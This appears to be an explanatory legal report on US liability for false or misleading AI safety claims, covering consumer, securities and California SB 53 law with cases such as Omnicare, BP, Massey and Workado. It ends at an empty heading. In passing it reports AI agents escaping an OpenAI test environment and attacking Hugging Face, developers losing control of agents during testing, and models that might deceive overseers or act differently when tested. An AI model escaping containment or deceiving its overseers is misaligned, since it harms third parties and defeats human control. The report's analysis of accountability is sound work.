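# Legal liability for false or misleading AI safety claims

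## What counts as an AI safety claim and which laws punish a false one

Companies that build AI systems often say publicly that they have tested a model, that safeguards will block its misuse, or that staff monitor what it does. If such a safety claim is false or misleading, the company can be liable under several bodies of law. Very little of that law mentions AI. Most of it developed to regulate advertising and the sale of shares, and lawyers are now applying it to claims that outsiders find unusually hard to check because the developer holds the test results and logs.

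Disputes over safety claims usually start with an incident that does not match what the developer had told people. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the breach for about a week and later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI replied that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the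 problem and that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

A safety claim can sometimes be challenged by comparing it with a second document, even if no incident has occurred. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the launch of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex with the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards OpenAI will apply at each level of risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group alleged that the model had triggered the framework's "high" threshold for cybersecurity, yet OpenAI seemed to have released it without the safeguards the framework requires at that level against deception and sabotage by the model. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework but granted that the wording was ambiguous, so the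 dispute is mostly about what the company had promised.

### Where developers make safety claims

An AI safety claim is a statement by a developer or seller that an AI system is safe, tested, safeguarded, monitored or compliant with a safety policy. These claims appear in documents with different readers, and the law that applies depends largely on who those readers are.

Companies write launch posts for customers and the press. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistakenly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it, while Anthropic told customers that its new models would intervene in medical or biology questions 85% less often. Both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public, so potential investors were also an audience for the posts. The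 85% figure is a claim about safeguards that someone with the data could check, but it is ambiguous because the safeguards could be either more accurate or simply looser.

A system card is a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. The card for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex contains results from tests on forbidden content and the model's classification under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the high cybersecurity threshold but could not rule it out, so it was activating the safeguards for that level. Researchers, journalists and the security staff of corporate buyers read these cards closely.

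A frontier AI framework is a document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk across its models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish one if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must cover governance, mitigation, cybersecurity and the risks of using models inside the company, though developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. Smaller companies that train models of that size don't have to publish a framework, but they must still publish a transparency report before deploying such a model, covering matters such as its intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must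 also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. A system card can serve as the transparency report. Documents that labs once wrote voluntarily are therefore now partly legal filings, and regulators can read them as such.

Companies make safety claims to potential buyers on sales pages and to legislators deciding whether to regulate in testimony. Lying to Congress can be a crime even if no customer or investor heard the testimony.

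Safety claims also appear in the prospectus, which goes to people buying shares. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, on October 26. The SEC declared it effective on November 18, and on the same day Anthropic (2026) priced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies write the risk factors defensively, since investors can hardly accuse them of hiding a risk that they disclosed. Sales copy tends to play risks down. A company that publishes both has to keep them consistent, and a plaintiff's lawyer will compare them.

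### How a false safety claim differs from AI washing

AI washing means overstating to customers or investors what AI a company uses or what its AI can do. Regulators have more experience with it than with safety claims. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) describes banks that relabel scripted chatbots as AI, and automated investment advisers that do the same with preset portfolio templates. The SEC found that one investment firm, Delphia, had falsely claimed that its AI used client data to gain an investing advantage; Delphia had admitted to SEC examiners that it had not developed the capability. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, brought a comparable case over a service called "Active Listening", whose sellers claimed to target advertisements using conversations picked up by people's smart devices. The FTC alleged that they were actually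 reselling email lists from data brokers (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

In cases like these, the product does less than the seller claimed, and the loss falls on a customer who paid too much and had at least some chance of noticing. Safety claims are often wrong for the opposite reason, because the system can do more than the developer disclosed, such as escape its test environment. The victims may never have bought anything. Hugging Face, for example, was a bystander to someone else's experiment when it suffered the July attack. Customers also learn little about safety from ordinary use, because a safeguard that fails once in a million conversations will look perfect to nearly everyone who relies on it.

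The SEC's case against Vale, a Brazilian mining company, may be a better precedent. The SEC alleged that Vale had knowingly misrepresented the safety of its dams before the collapse at Brumadinho, which killed 270 people. Vale later settled. Velikodny uses the case as a model for prosecuting AI washing because the SEC compared the company's repeated public assurances with internal documents that contradicted them. The case seems to fit AI safety claims even more closely, because a false safety claim also concerns a disaster that has not happened yet.

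The boundary is sometimes unclear. Velikodny also counts failing to disclose AI's known weaknesses, such as biased output, as AI washing. A security product that fails to stop intruders is both less capable and less safe than its seller claimed.

### Deception, materiality and scienter

In consumer law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choice. The seller's state of mind does not matter, and a regulator does not have to show that any customer was misled. For example, a developer deceives its customers if it advertises a model as "tested by outside experts" when the experts saw only an earlier version, even if the marketing staff believed the claim.

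A fact is material if it is important enough to affect the decision of a reasonable buyer or investor. The Supreme Court gave a more exact test for investors in *TSC Industries v. Northway* and *Basic v. Levinson*, which requires a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. A bank choosing a model to handle payments would care that the developer had switched off monitoring during the tests it cites, but not that the system card gives the wrong date for one of them.

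Under *Basic*, courts also weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected cost, $10 million, as a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million. Courts do not literally multiply the two, but this reasoning makes it hard for a developer to dismiss a catastrophe as immaterial merely because it is unlikely.

Scienter is intent to deceive, or recklessness about the truth. A chief executive who reads an incident report about an agent escaping a test, then assures investors that this has never happened, has scienter. If the staff never passed the report on, the executive probably lacks scienter, unless ignoring other warning signs was itself reckless. A company that knows little about what its own systems are doing may therefore find it easier to defend against a charge of securities fraud than a charge of consumer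 deception, where sincerity is no defense.

### Five legal routes

The main routes in US law overlap, and a single sentence in a launch post can open more than one of them.

| Route | Who sues | Whom the statement must mislead | Is intent necessary? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal advertising law (Section 5 of the FTC Act) | The FTC | Reasonable consumers, small businesses included; a likelihood is enough | No | An order against further misstatements, often by consent; in some cases money |
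| Securities law (Rule 10b-5 and the rules on prospectuses) | The SEC; investors who bought or sold | A reasonable investor | Yes under Rule 10b-5; generally no for a company's false prospectus and for some SEC charges | Penalties, surrender of profits, damages for investors |
| State consumer law (in California, the Unfair Competition Law, or UCL) | State attorneys general, some local prosecutors | Reasonable members of the public; a likelihood is enough | Usually no | Injunction, restitution, civil penalties |
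| Private suits | Users, competitors, sometimes advocacy groups | Usually the plaintiff, who must also show a loss; in a competitor's suit, the customers | Yes for common-law fraud; no for many claims under statutes | Damages, restitution, injunction |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | No particular person; a materially false or misleading statement is enough | No, though the law spares reasonable statements made in good faith | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

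In the securities row, Rule 10b-5 (the general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities) requires scienter. But a company that sells shares under a materially false registration statement is generally liable to the buyers whether or not it knew of the error. Since November 18, Anthropic has been exposed to this stricter rule for any safety statements in its prospectus.

Comparing the penalties per violation can also mislead. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each OpenAI defendant under the UCL, along with restitution and the surrender of profits, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It would take 400 such violations to match the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. That number is easy to reach if a court counts every user who received a misleading statement, but hard to reach if it counts only the statements.

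Which of these laws are enforced depends on who holds office. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its investigations and orders for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to DiResta, the FTC has as a result pulled back from attacking AI tools themselves but still pursues false claims about them. But none of the cases in that review concerns a frontier developer's safety claims. Velikodny expects the SEC, also under new leadership, to press less hard on ambiguous or aspirational statements, although the law has not changed. State attorneys general have been more willing to sue a frontier developer. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and California did so five months later.

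### False statements and unsafe products

A suit over a false safety claim concerns what the developer said, while a suit over an unsafe product concerns whether a design flaw or missing warning made the product unreasonably dangerous and injured someone. Either wrong can occur without the other. A developer that invents an outside audit has made a false claim even if its model never harms anyone. If a developer tells buyers truthfully and prominently that its model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, it has deceived no one about that risk, but it may still owe damages to someone the advice injures.

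The FTC now draws much the same line. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the agency said that an AI system's wrong answers do not by themselves violate the FTC Act, but that misrepresenting how likely they are can. In December 2025, it had set aside an order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. The agency concluded that the original complaint was based on what users might do with the tool, and did not allege that Rytr had created any deceptive material or knew that users would.

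Plaintiffs often plead both wrongs anyway. In a pending case, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deploying a product that encourages self-harm and violence "while falsely assuring users it was safe". California has joined its UCL claim to one for public nuisance, a doctrine that covers interference with rights shared by a whole community and lets a court order the defendant to remove the hazard. The UCL itself covers conduct as well as speech, since it bars unlawful and unfair practices as well as fraudulent ones.

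Plaintiffs may plead both product liability and deception partly because the same documents can support both claims. An internal memo showing that a developer knew of a danger may also show that its public reassurance was false. Pleading both also gives the plaintiff a second claim if one fails. Smalley notes that several private suits allege that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides or violent crimes. In suits like these, the plaintiff usually has to prove that the product caused the injury, and the defendant can argue that software is not a "product" or that the user's own acts broke the chain of causation. A state suing over a false statement generally does not have to prove injury or causation, but it loses if the assurance was too vague for anyone to rely on.

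The two theories can conflict, though. A developer's public warnings about its own technology help to prove that it foresaw the harm, which a negligence claim requires, but they also make it harder to argue that the developer misled anyone about the danger. Either side could use a risk factor about existential risk, like the one in Anthropic's prospectus, as evidence.

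## How to tell a factual safety claim from puffery, opinion or promise

A court first asks whether a safety claim is the kind of statement that can be false in law, and then whether it is false. Courts distinguish measurable facts, puffery, opinions, promises and half-truths, and the category determines what the plaintiff has to prove. If a statement is only puffery, the plaintiff loses, however dangerous the product was. One sentence can belong to several categories.

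Two securities cases about physical safety are probably the best guide to how courts would classify AI safety claims. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners, and shareholders sued the owner, Massey Energy, over its statements about safety. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia refused to dismiss the suit in *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2012). Later that month, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and BP's shareholders brought a similar suit. Keith Ellison, a federal judge in Texas, dismissed part of it and let the rest continue in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (2012).

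Both judges were ruling on motions to dismiss, so they assumed the shareholders' allegations were true and asked only whether those allegations amounted to fraud. Both cases later settled, and no jury decided whether the statements were false. The final judgment in the BP case came in February 2017, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

### Measurable facts

A statement of fact asserts something definite that evidence could confirm or refute. The U.S. Supreme Court gave an example in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). If a chief executive says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, and a competitor launched a sharper one a month ago, she has made an untrue statement of fact even if she hasn't heard about the new product. Her ignorance may still protect her under a law that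 requires scienter.

Massey's injury rate was a claim of this kind. The company told investors that injuries that kept miners from their normal work for at least a day had fallen from 2.05 per 200,000 hours worked in 2007 to 1.67 in 2009. In September 2010, under scrutiny after the explosion, it corrected those figures to 2.63 and 2.33. The rate had fallen, but the corrected figure for 2009 was 40% higher than the one Massey had first published.

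The West Virginia court readily found that the rate could matter to investors, because Massey had promoted it in press releases, securities filings and meetings with analysts. An AI developer that puts a percentage at the top of a launch post would likewise struggle to argue later that the figure didn't matter.

The injury rate also shows how a precise number can depend on a distorted count. Miners testified that Massey discouraged injured workers from filing the paperwork that would have added them to the total, and a union president testified that it offered them light duties instead. The share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses is open to the same problem, since it depends on which requests the developer tried and what it counted as a refusal. (Whether a developer held good enough evidence for its number is a separate question, which advertising law calls substantiation.)

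### Puffery

Puffery is praise too vague or too plainly exaggerated for anyone to rely on. The usual test is whether anyone could measure the claim against a standard. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became a factual claim once Papa John's ran it with advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what customers bought. A developer that simply calls its model "safer" is probably puffing, but if it puts the word above a chart of rivals' test scores, it is probably making a comparison that can be false.

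BP's executives had said for years that safety was their "number one priority" and that they were making "real progress". In *In re BP*, Judge Ellison held that such general statements were "too squishy, too untethered to anything measurable", quoting an earlier case against the tire maker Bridgestone. The shareholders had alleged specific failures, but he reasoned that no facts could confirm or refute "progress" in general.

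Six weeks later, the West Virginia court allowed claims over similar language to proceed. Massey had said that safety was its "job one every day" and that it was a "recognized industry leader in safety". The court found that these statements described past achievements and current goals, that they could be tested, and that Massey had made them more important to investors by linking safety to productivity. This reasoning is convincing for "industry leader", since anyone can compare a mining company's deaths and citations with those of its competitors, and the shareholders alleged that Massey had the worst fatality rate in the country. It is harder to see how "job one" differs from BP's "number one priority". A lawyer could not safely promise an AI developer that a court would dismiss a claim over "safety is our top priority".

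Still, rulings on general language have usually been closer to the BP ruling. According to the law firm Shearman & Sterling, a court in a 2018 case over the safety of Anadarko Petroleum's gas wells dismissed all but one of the challenged statements as opinion or "corporate cheerleading", and rejected the claim over the last because the investors had not adequately alleged scienter. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication* describes an appeal over an earlier BP pipeline spill, in which the court allowed claims over every challenged statement except the chief executive's remark about "world class" leak detection.

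Whether a statement is puffery also depends on its audience. Judge Ellison relied partly on the idea that investors and analysts are too sophisticated to act on vague optimism. That reasoning is weaker for a parent choosing a chatbot for a child, so a statement that is puffery in an earnings call might be deceptive in an advertisement.

### Opinions

Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it took kickbacks from those manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued as well. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, since someone who says "I believe" admits that they might be mistaken.

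But starting a sentence with "we believe" does not make it immune. An opinion can still lead to liability in three ways:

- The speaker does not hold it. An executive who says "I believe our practices are lawful" while thinking the opposite has misstated her own belief. (If the practices turn out to be lawful after all, there is no liability.)
- It contains a false fact. "I believe our televisions are the sharpest because we use a patented technology" is an untrue statement if the company has no such technology.
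- It implies a basis that does not exist. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" expect that the company made some meaningful legal inquiry. They could be misled if it never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite.

The third way is the most important for AI developers. "We believe this model is safe to release" implies that someone tested the model and that the results broadly support the conclusion. The statement could mislead if the developer had barely tested the model, or if its safety team had advised against release, even if the executive who signed off was sincere. The Supreme Court noted that listeners are especially likely to infer a factual basis when the speaker has special knowledge they lack. A developer knows far more about its model's tests than almost anyone outside the company.

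But the Court did not require a company to disclose every fact that cuts against its opinion. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company can say that it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning the junior lawyer, even if the junior lawyer was right. A court would presumably treat one dissenting safety tester among seven the same way. Readers must also take hedges and disclaimers into account, and they can expect more investigation behind a specific opinion than behind a general one. For example, a reader who sees "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" can infer that someone counted the TVs.

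A plaintiff must also identify particular facts about the inquiry the speaker did or did not make, which the Court called "no small task for an investor". This may be the largest obstacle in AI cases, because outsiders usually learn such facts only after a leak, an investigation or a lawsuit that has survived dismissal.

*Omnicare* concerned the strict liability rule for registration statements, but lower courts have since applied its reasoning to fraud claims under Rule 10b-5.

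### Promises and aspirations

A promise or other statement about the future is generally actionable only if it was false when the speaker made it, for example because the company had already decided not to do what it promised. Breaking the promise later does not by itself make it false. Federal securities law adds a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, except those made in an initial public offering. It protects the company if the company gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without such warnings, the plaintiff must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

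Companies lose much of this protection when they report on how well they are keeping a promise. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, BP commissioned an expert panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. BP accepted the panel's recommendations on process safety (the prevention of fires, leaks and explosions) and repeatedly told investors that it was making "good progress" on them. In *In re BP*, Judge Ellison rejected the claims over "progress" in general but let the claims over these statements proceed, because the panel's report gave him something to measure progress against. He added that even a promise can become misleading if the company repeats it so often that it amounts to a statement of current compliance.

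A frontier AI framework could serve the same purpose as the Baker panel's report. A court has no way to check "we are committed to responsible development," but it can compare "we followed our framework for this release" with each requirement in the document. The comparison is easier when the framework is more precise.

A claim about a future emergency can also be a claim about present capacity. Before the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP filed a response plan stating that it and its subcontractors could recover about 491,721 barrels of oil a day from a spill in the Gulf. Shareholders who sued BP alleged that the well leaked about 60,000 barrels a day and that seven weeks into the spill BP was recovering only 15,000. They also alleged that the plan's named wildlife expert had died several years before BP filed it. The court let the shareholders' claims over the plan proceed. By the same logic,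 "we can shut down any agent within five minutes" is a claim about the controls a developer has today, and a failed drill last month would be evidence that it is false.

Claims over other BP statements failed because the shareholders had not alleged facts showing that the statements were false. BP had said that safe operations would come before cost cutting. The shareholders pointed to layoffs and a reorganization, but alleged nothing to show that these had weakened BP's safety program. They also argued that earlier accidents proved BP's claim that it could manage risk was false. Judge Ellison answered that this confused risk with falsity, since a company in a dangerous business can manage its risks and still have accidents. A plaintiff who shows only that users have jailbroken a chatbot (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards) would face the same objection if the developer had claimed merely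 to manage misuse.

Proving that a statement is false may not be enough. A BP executive told Congress that the company did not tolerate retaliation against workers who raised safety concerns. Judge Ellison found that the shareholders had alleged enough facts to contradict this, including the firing of an engineer whose concerns BP's own ombudsman later substantiated. Yet a later ruling in the same case, *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2013), lists three themes as having survived, and the statement about retaliation fits none of them.

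### Half-truths and net impressions

A half-truth is a literally true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The leading case on how half-truths differ from silence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a type of fuel oil that was about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule capping sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. When Macquarie announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell 41%.

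An investor sued, arguing that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat. The Court held unanimously that a "pure omission", in which a company says nothing, cannot support a private suit under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. The plaintiff has to identify something the company said and show that the missing fact made it misleading. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure requirements, and investors can sue under other rules over a prospectus that omits a fact the law requires it to include.

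Suppose agents escaped a developer's test environment ten times last year. If the developer has never discussed the subject, *Macquarie* probably protects it from an investor's suit under that rule. If the developer wrote "our monitoring caught two escapes last year", the sentence may be true, but it misleads readers about how often escapes happen and how well the monitoring works.

Massey also warned investors in its risk disclosures that safety violations "occur from time to time". According to the complaint, regulators issued more than 500 citations to Upper Big Branch in the year before the explosion and shut down parts of the mine 54 times in 2009. The West Virginia court held that this record was inconsistent on its face with "from time to time". A company can mislead investors by describing a risk as occasional or hypothetical when it knows that the problem is already routine.

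Massey replied that investors could have found every citation on the regulator's website. This "truth-on-the-market" defense requires the company to show that the correct information reached the market with enough intensity and credibility to offset the misleading impression. The court would not decide that question so early in the case, but added that the website could not have revealed Massey's alleged practice of warning miners when inspectors arrived. AI developers will probably try a version of this defense by pointing to a caveat deep inside a long system card.

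A company can also tell a half-truth by overstating what a safeguard covers. BP's chief executive said its new safety management system governed "every BP project, site, operation and facility". According to the shareholders' amended complaint, which the Texas court summarized in 2013, the system did not apply to rigs that BP leased from contractors, and in early 2010 those rigs, including Deepwater Horizon, were working on six of BP's seven Gulf wells. Statements about the system were still among the alleged misstatements when the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, reviewed whether the shareholders could sue as a class. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it said a safety policy covers "all our models" but exempted models it uses only internally.

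In consumer law, the FTC and the courts judge an advertisement by its "net impression", meaning what a reasonable person would take from the whole of it. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company mailed checks for small amounts, and anyone who cashed one agreed to pay monthly fees for internet service. The small print disclosed this, but the court still found the mailing deceptive because the check looked like a refund or rebate, and most people would not expect cashing it to sign them up for anything.

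An advertisement can therefore make a claim without stating it. Suppose a developer advertises a chatbot for schools, with a photograph of a classroom beside the words "blocks 99% of harmful requests". Parents would reasonably assume that the developer had tested the kinds of requests children type. If it tested only requests for help with weapons, the advertisement could be deceptive even though the figure is correct, and a footnote describing the test might not change that.

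### Eight AI safety claims, sorted

The claims below date from November 2025 onward. Two come from Google's launch post for Gemini 3 and one from Anthropic's launch post for Claude Opus 4.5, both published that month. The others are paraphrased claims by OpenAI and Anthropic from the previous section.

| Claim | Class | What would make it false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 3 is "our most secure model yet" | Superlative; fact or puffery depending on context | An earlier Google model resisted attacks better in comparable tests |
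| Google: Gemini 3 had the "most comprehensive set of safety evaluations" of any Google model | Fact about process | An earlier model went through a wider set of tests |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.5 is, "we suspect, the best-aligned frontier model by any developer" | Opinion | Anthropic did not suspect this, had not compared rival models, or had results pointing the other way |
| Anthropic: new models will intervene in medical or biology questions 85% less often | Percentage; fact and forecast | The measured drop was smaller, or the test questions were unlike those customers ask |
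| OpenAI: no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reaches the "high" cybersecurity threshold, but OpenAI cannot rule it out | Hedged opinion containing a fact | OpenAI already had tests showing that the model reached the threshold |
| OpenAI: models at the "high" level will have the safeguards its framework requires | Commitment | OpenAI had already decided not to apply them, or implied that it was applying them when it was not |
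| OpenAI: Astra's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work | Risk warning | OpenAI knew that this was already happening routinely |
| OpenAI, as the California Attorney General describes its assurances: it tests experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | Fact about process | Tests ran for long periods without anyone, or any working system, watching them |

Google's superlative is easier to check than a plain "safest" because it compares the model only with Google's own earlier ones. A court might still call it puffery if it stood alone. Anthropic's claim is broader because it ranks the model against every other developer's, but "we suspect" makes it an opinion. Under *Omnicare*, a plaintiff would therefore have to challenge Anthropic's sincerity or the comparison behind the claim. Showing that a rival's model was better aligned would not be enough.

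The 85% figure could be accurate and still mislead. If looser safeguards explain it, customers who assumed the protection was unchanged might have a legal claim based on a half-truth. That claim would depend largely on what else the company told them.

Ambiguous wording, like that in the framework OpenAI and the Midas Project are arguing over, helps a defendant accused of knowingly breaking a promise. It helps less against a charge of consumer deception, which depends on how reasonable readers understood the words.

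The last claim is already in litigation. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI also assured the public that its safeguards included robust monitoring, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. "Robust" is vague enough that a court might treat it as puffery, whereas whether oversight was "constant" is a question of fact. The complaint's introduction paraphrases these assurances, so the case may depend on OpenAI's exact words. The 80 incidents don't prove that oversight lapsed, since a company can watch a test constantly and still lose control of it. The allegation that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only from Hugging Face is better evidence that nobody was watching closely.

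## How to test the evidence behind a claim: the Federal Trade Commission's standard and its AI cases

Federal advertising law requires a company to have good evidence for an objective claim before making it. A company that makes such a claim about safety without that evidence breaks the law, even if nobody has shown the claim to be false. This rule is especially useful against AI developers because an outsider can rarely prove that a model is unsafe, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask a developer which tests it had when it published the claim.

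### What Section 5 prohibits

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Under the usual test, which comes from a policy statement by the FTC (1983), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something material. If the seller targets a particular group, such as children or doctors, the FTC asks what would mislead a reasonable member of that group.

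The FTC will seldom need separate proof that a safety claim was material. It presumes that express claims are material, because companies don't usually pay to advertise things their customers don't care about. It also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety.

A seller is liable if one reasonable meaning of its claim is false, even if another is true. Suppose a developer says "we test every model before release" but means only each new generation of model. If reasonable customers would think the claim also covers the smaller updates the developer ships every few weeks, and it doesn't test those, the claim is deceptive.

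The FTC added that it would look closely before suing over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because a seller that lies about them will lose repeat business. That reason hardly applies to AI safety, because customers learn little about it from ordinary use.

### Why a true claim can still be illegal

The substantiation rule dates from a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn product. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the FTC challenged claims that the product would anesthetize nerves in sunburned skin, and decided that a company needs a "reasonable basis" for such claims. Under *Pfizer*, the company must have this evidence before it makes the claim. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* explains that an advertiser without such evidence would violate Section 5 even if the claim was true and the product worked.

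In a second policy statement, from 1984, the FTC reasoned that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it, and that consumers would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew there was no such basis. So a developer that says its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests also implies that someone measured this. If nobody did, the developer has misled its customers, even if a later test finds that the model refuses 99.4%.

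The FTC may still use later evidence, such as the new test, to decide whether a case is worth bringing, to judge whether the developer's earlier evidence was adequate, or to decide how broad an order should be. A developer whose claim turns out to be true might well avoid a suit, because the FTC considers it often inappropriate to sue in that situation. The rule therefore matters most for claims that nobody can confirm even afterwards, which probably include many claims about rare and catastrophic failures.

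### How much evidence a safety claim needs

If an advertisement says a claim has a certain level of support, the company must have at least that much. A developer that writes "independent experts found no serious vulnerabilities" needs independent experts who looked for serious vulnerabilities and found none.

If the advertisement doesn't imply a particular level of support, the FTC applies the Pfizer factors. These are the type of claim, the type of product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors* (Beales, Muris and Pitofsky, 2012) describes this as a comparison of two kinds of error. The FTC can demand too little evidence and let false claims through, or demand too much and suppress true claims that would have helped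 buyers.

Three factors favor a demanding standard of evidence when a developer claims its chatbot will not help anyone make a biological weapon. A false claim could contribute to many deaths, customers can't check it, and the tests are cheap compared with training the model.

Gathering enough evidence is harder when failures are rare. If a developer tries *n* independent attacks and none succeeds, it can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand failed attacks would support a claim that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks succeed. To support "fewer than one in a million", the developer would need about three million failed attacks, and even then the result would cover only attacks like the ones it tried. A developer can easily substantiate "resisted all 1,000 attacks in our test", but would find it close to impossible to substantiate "will not help anyone".

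Health and safety claims generally need more support than other claims, as the law firm Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* notes. The FTC has usually required "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for them. This means tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, and that their profession generally accepts as yielding accurate and reliable results.

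The general acceptance requirement is hard to meet for AI safety claims. Researchers have no settled way to measure, for example, whether a model would deceive the people overseeing it, or whether it behaved well in a test only because it recognized the test. A developer could argue that it used the best available methods. The FTC could answer that if those methods can't support a claim, the company should make a weaker one. That answer seems stronger, at least for marketing, since a developer can nearly always describe what it tested without claiming that the model is safe.

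### Testing the product under the conditions in which people use it

Workado, a small Arizona company, sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98% accurate, and in some places 98.3%. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested whether the tool would be as accurate on its customers' texts, which were mostly marketing copy and other plain prose.

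Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results online. Workado took the 98.3% figure from their results on academic text. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-generated passages. Workado also advertised that the tool was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries and worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. According to the complaint, the students had used none of these in training.

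When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it described 53% as the tool's accuracy and compared the tool to a coin toss. In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught. Accuracy also counts the human-written text that it correctly left alone. If both figures come from one test with equal amounts of AI and human text, the model must have recognized about 96% of the human text, which is much better than a coin toss.

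The same distinction matters for AI safeguards. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing is 99.9% accurate. A developer that advertises its filter's accuracy could badly mislead customers about how many harmful requests the filter stops.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025). The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, which must be scientific where experts would expect that. Workado must have the evidence each time it makes or repeats a claim. It also had to tell its subscribers by email that, according to the FTC, it had no proof of the 98% figure.

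A similar order would be demanding for an AI developer, because the developer would need evidence each time it made a claim. A claim that was well supported in March might still be on the company's website in September, after several updates to the model. The developer would then need some reason to think the March tests still apply.

The order also describes the records that Workado must keep about its tests. They bind only Workado, but they are probably the FTC's most detailed account of what good evidence for an AI claim looks like. They include:

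- the reasons for choosing the test's methods and metrics;
- the test data, where it came from and how the company processed it;
- the steps taken to avoid overlap between training data and test data, since a model can score well on questions it has already seen;
- the reasons for thinking that the test data suits the ways customers will use the product;
- statistical analyses, including preliminary ones;
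- any evidence that contradicts or qualifies the claim, including customer complaints.

The last of these would make it hard for a company to run ten tests and advertise only the best result. The order requires the company's evidence to be judged "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", so the other nine results count too.

### Undefined words and absolute claims

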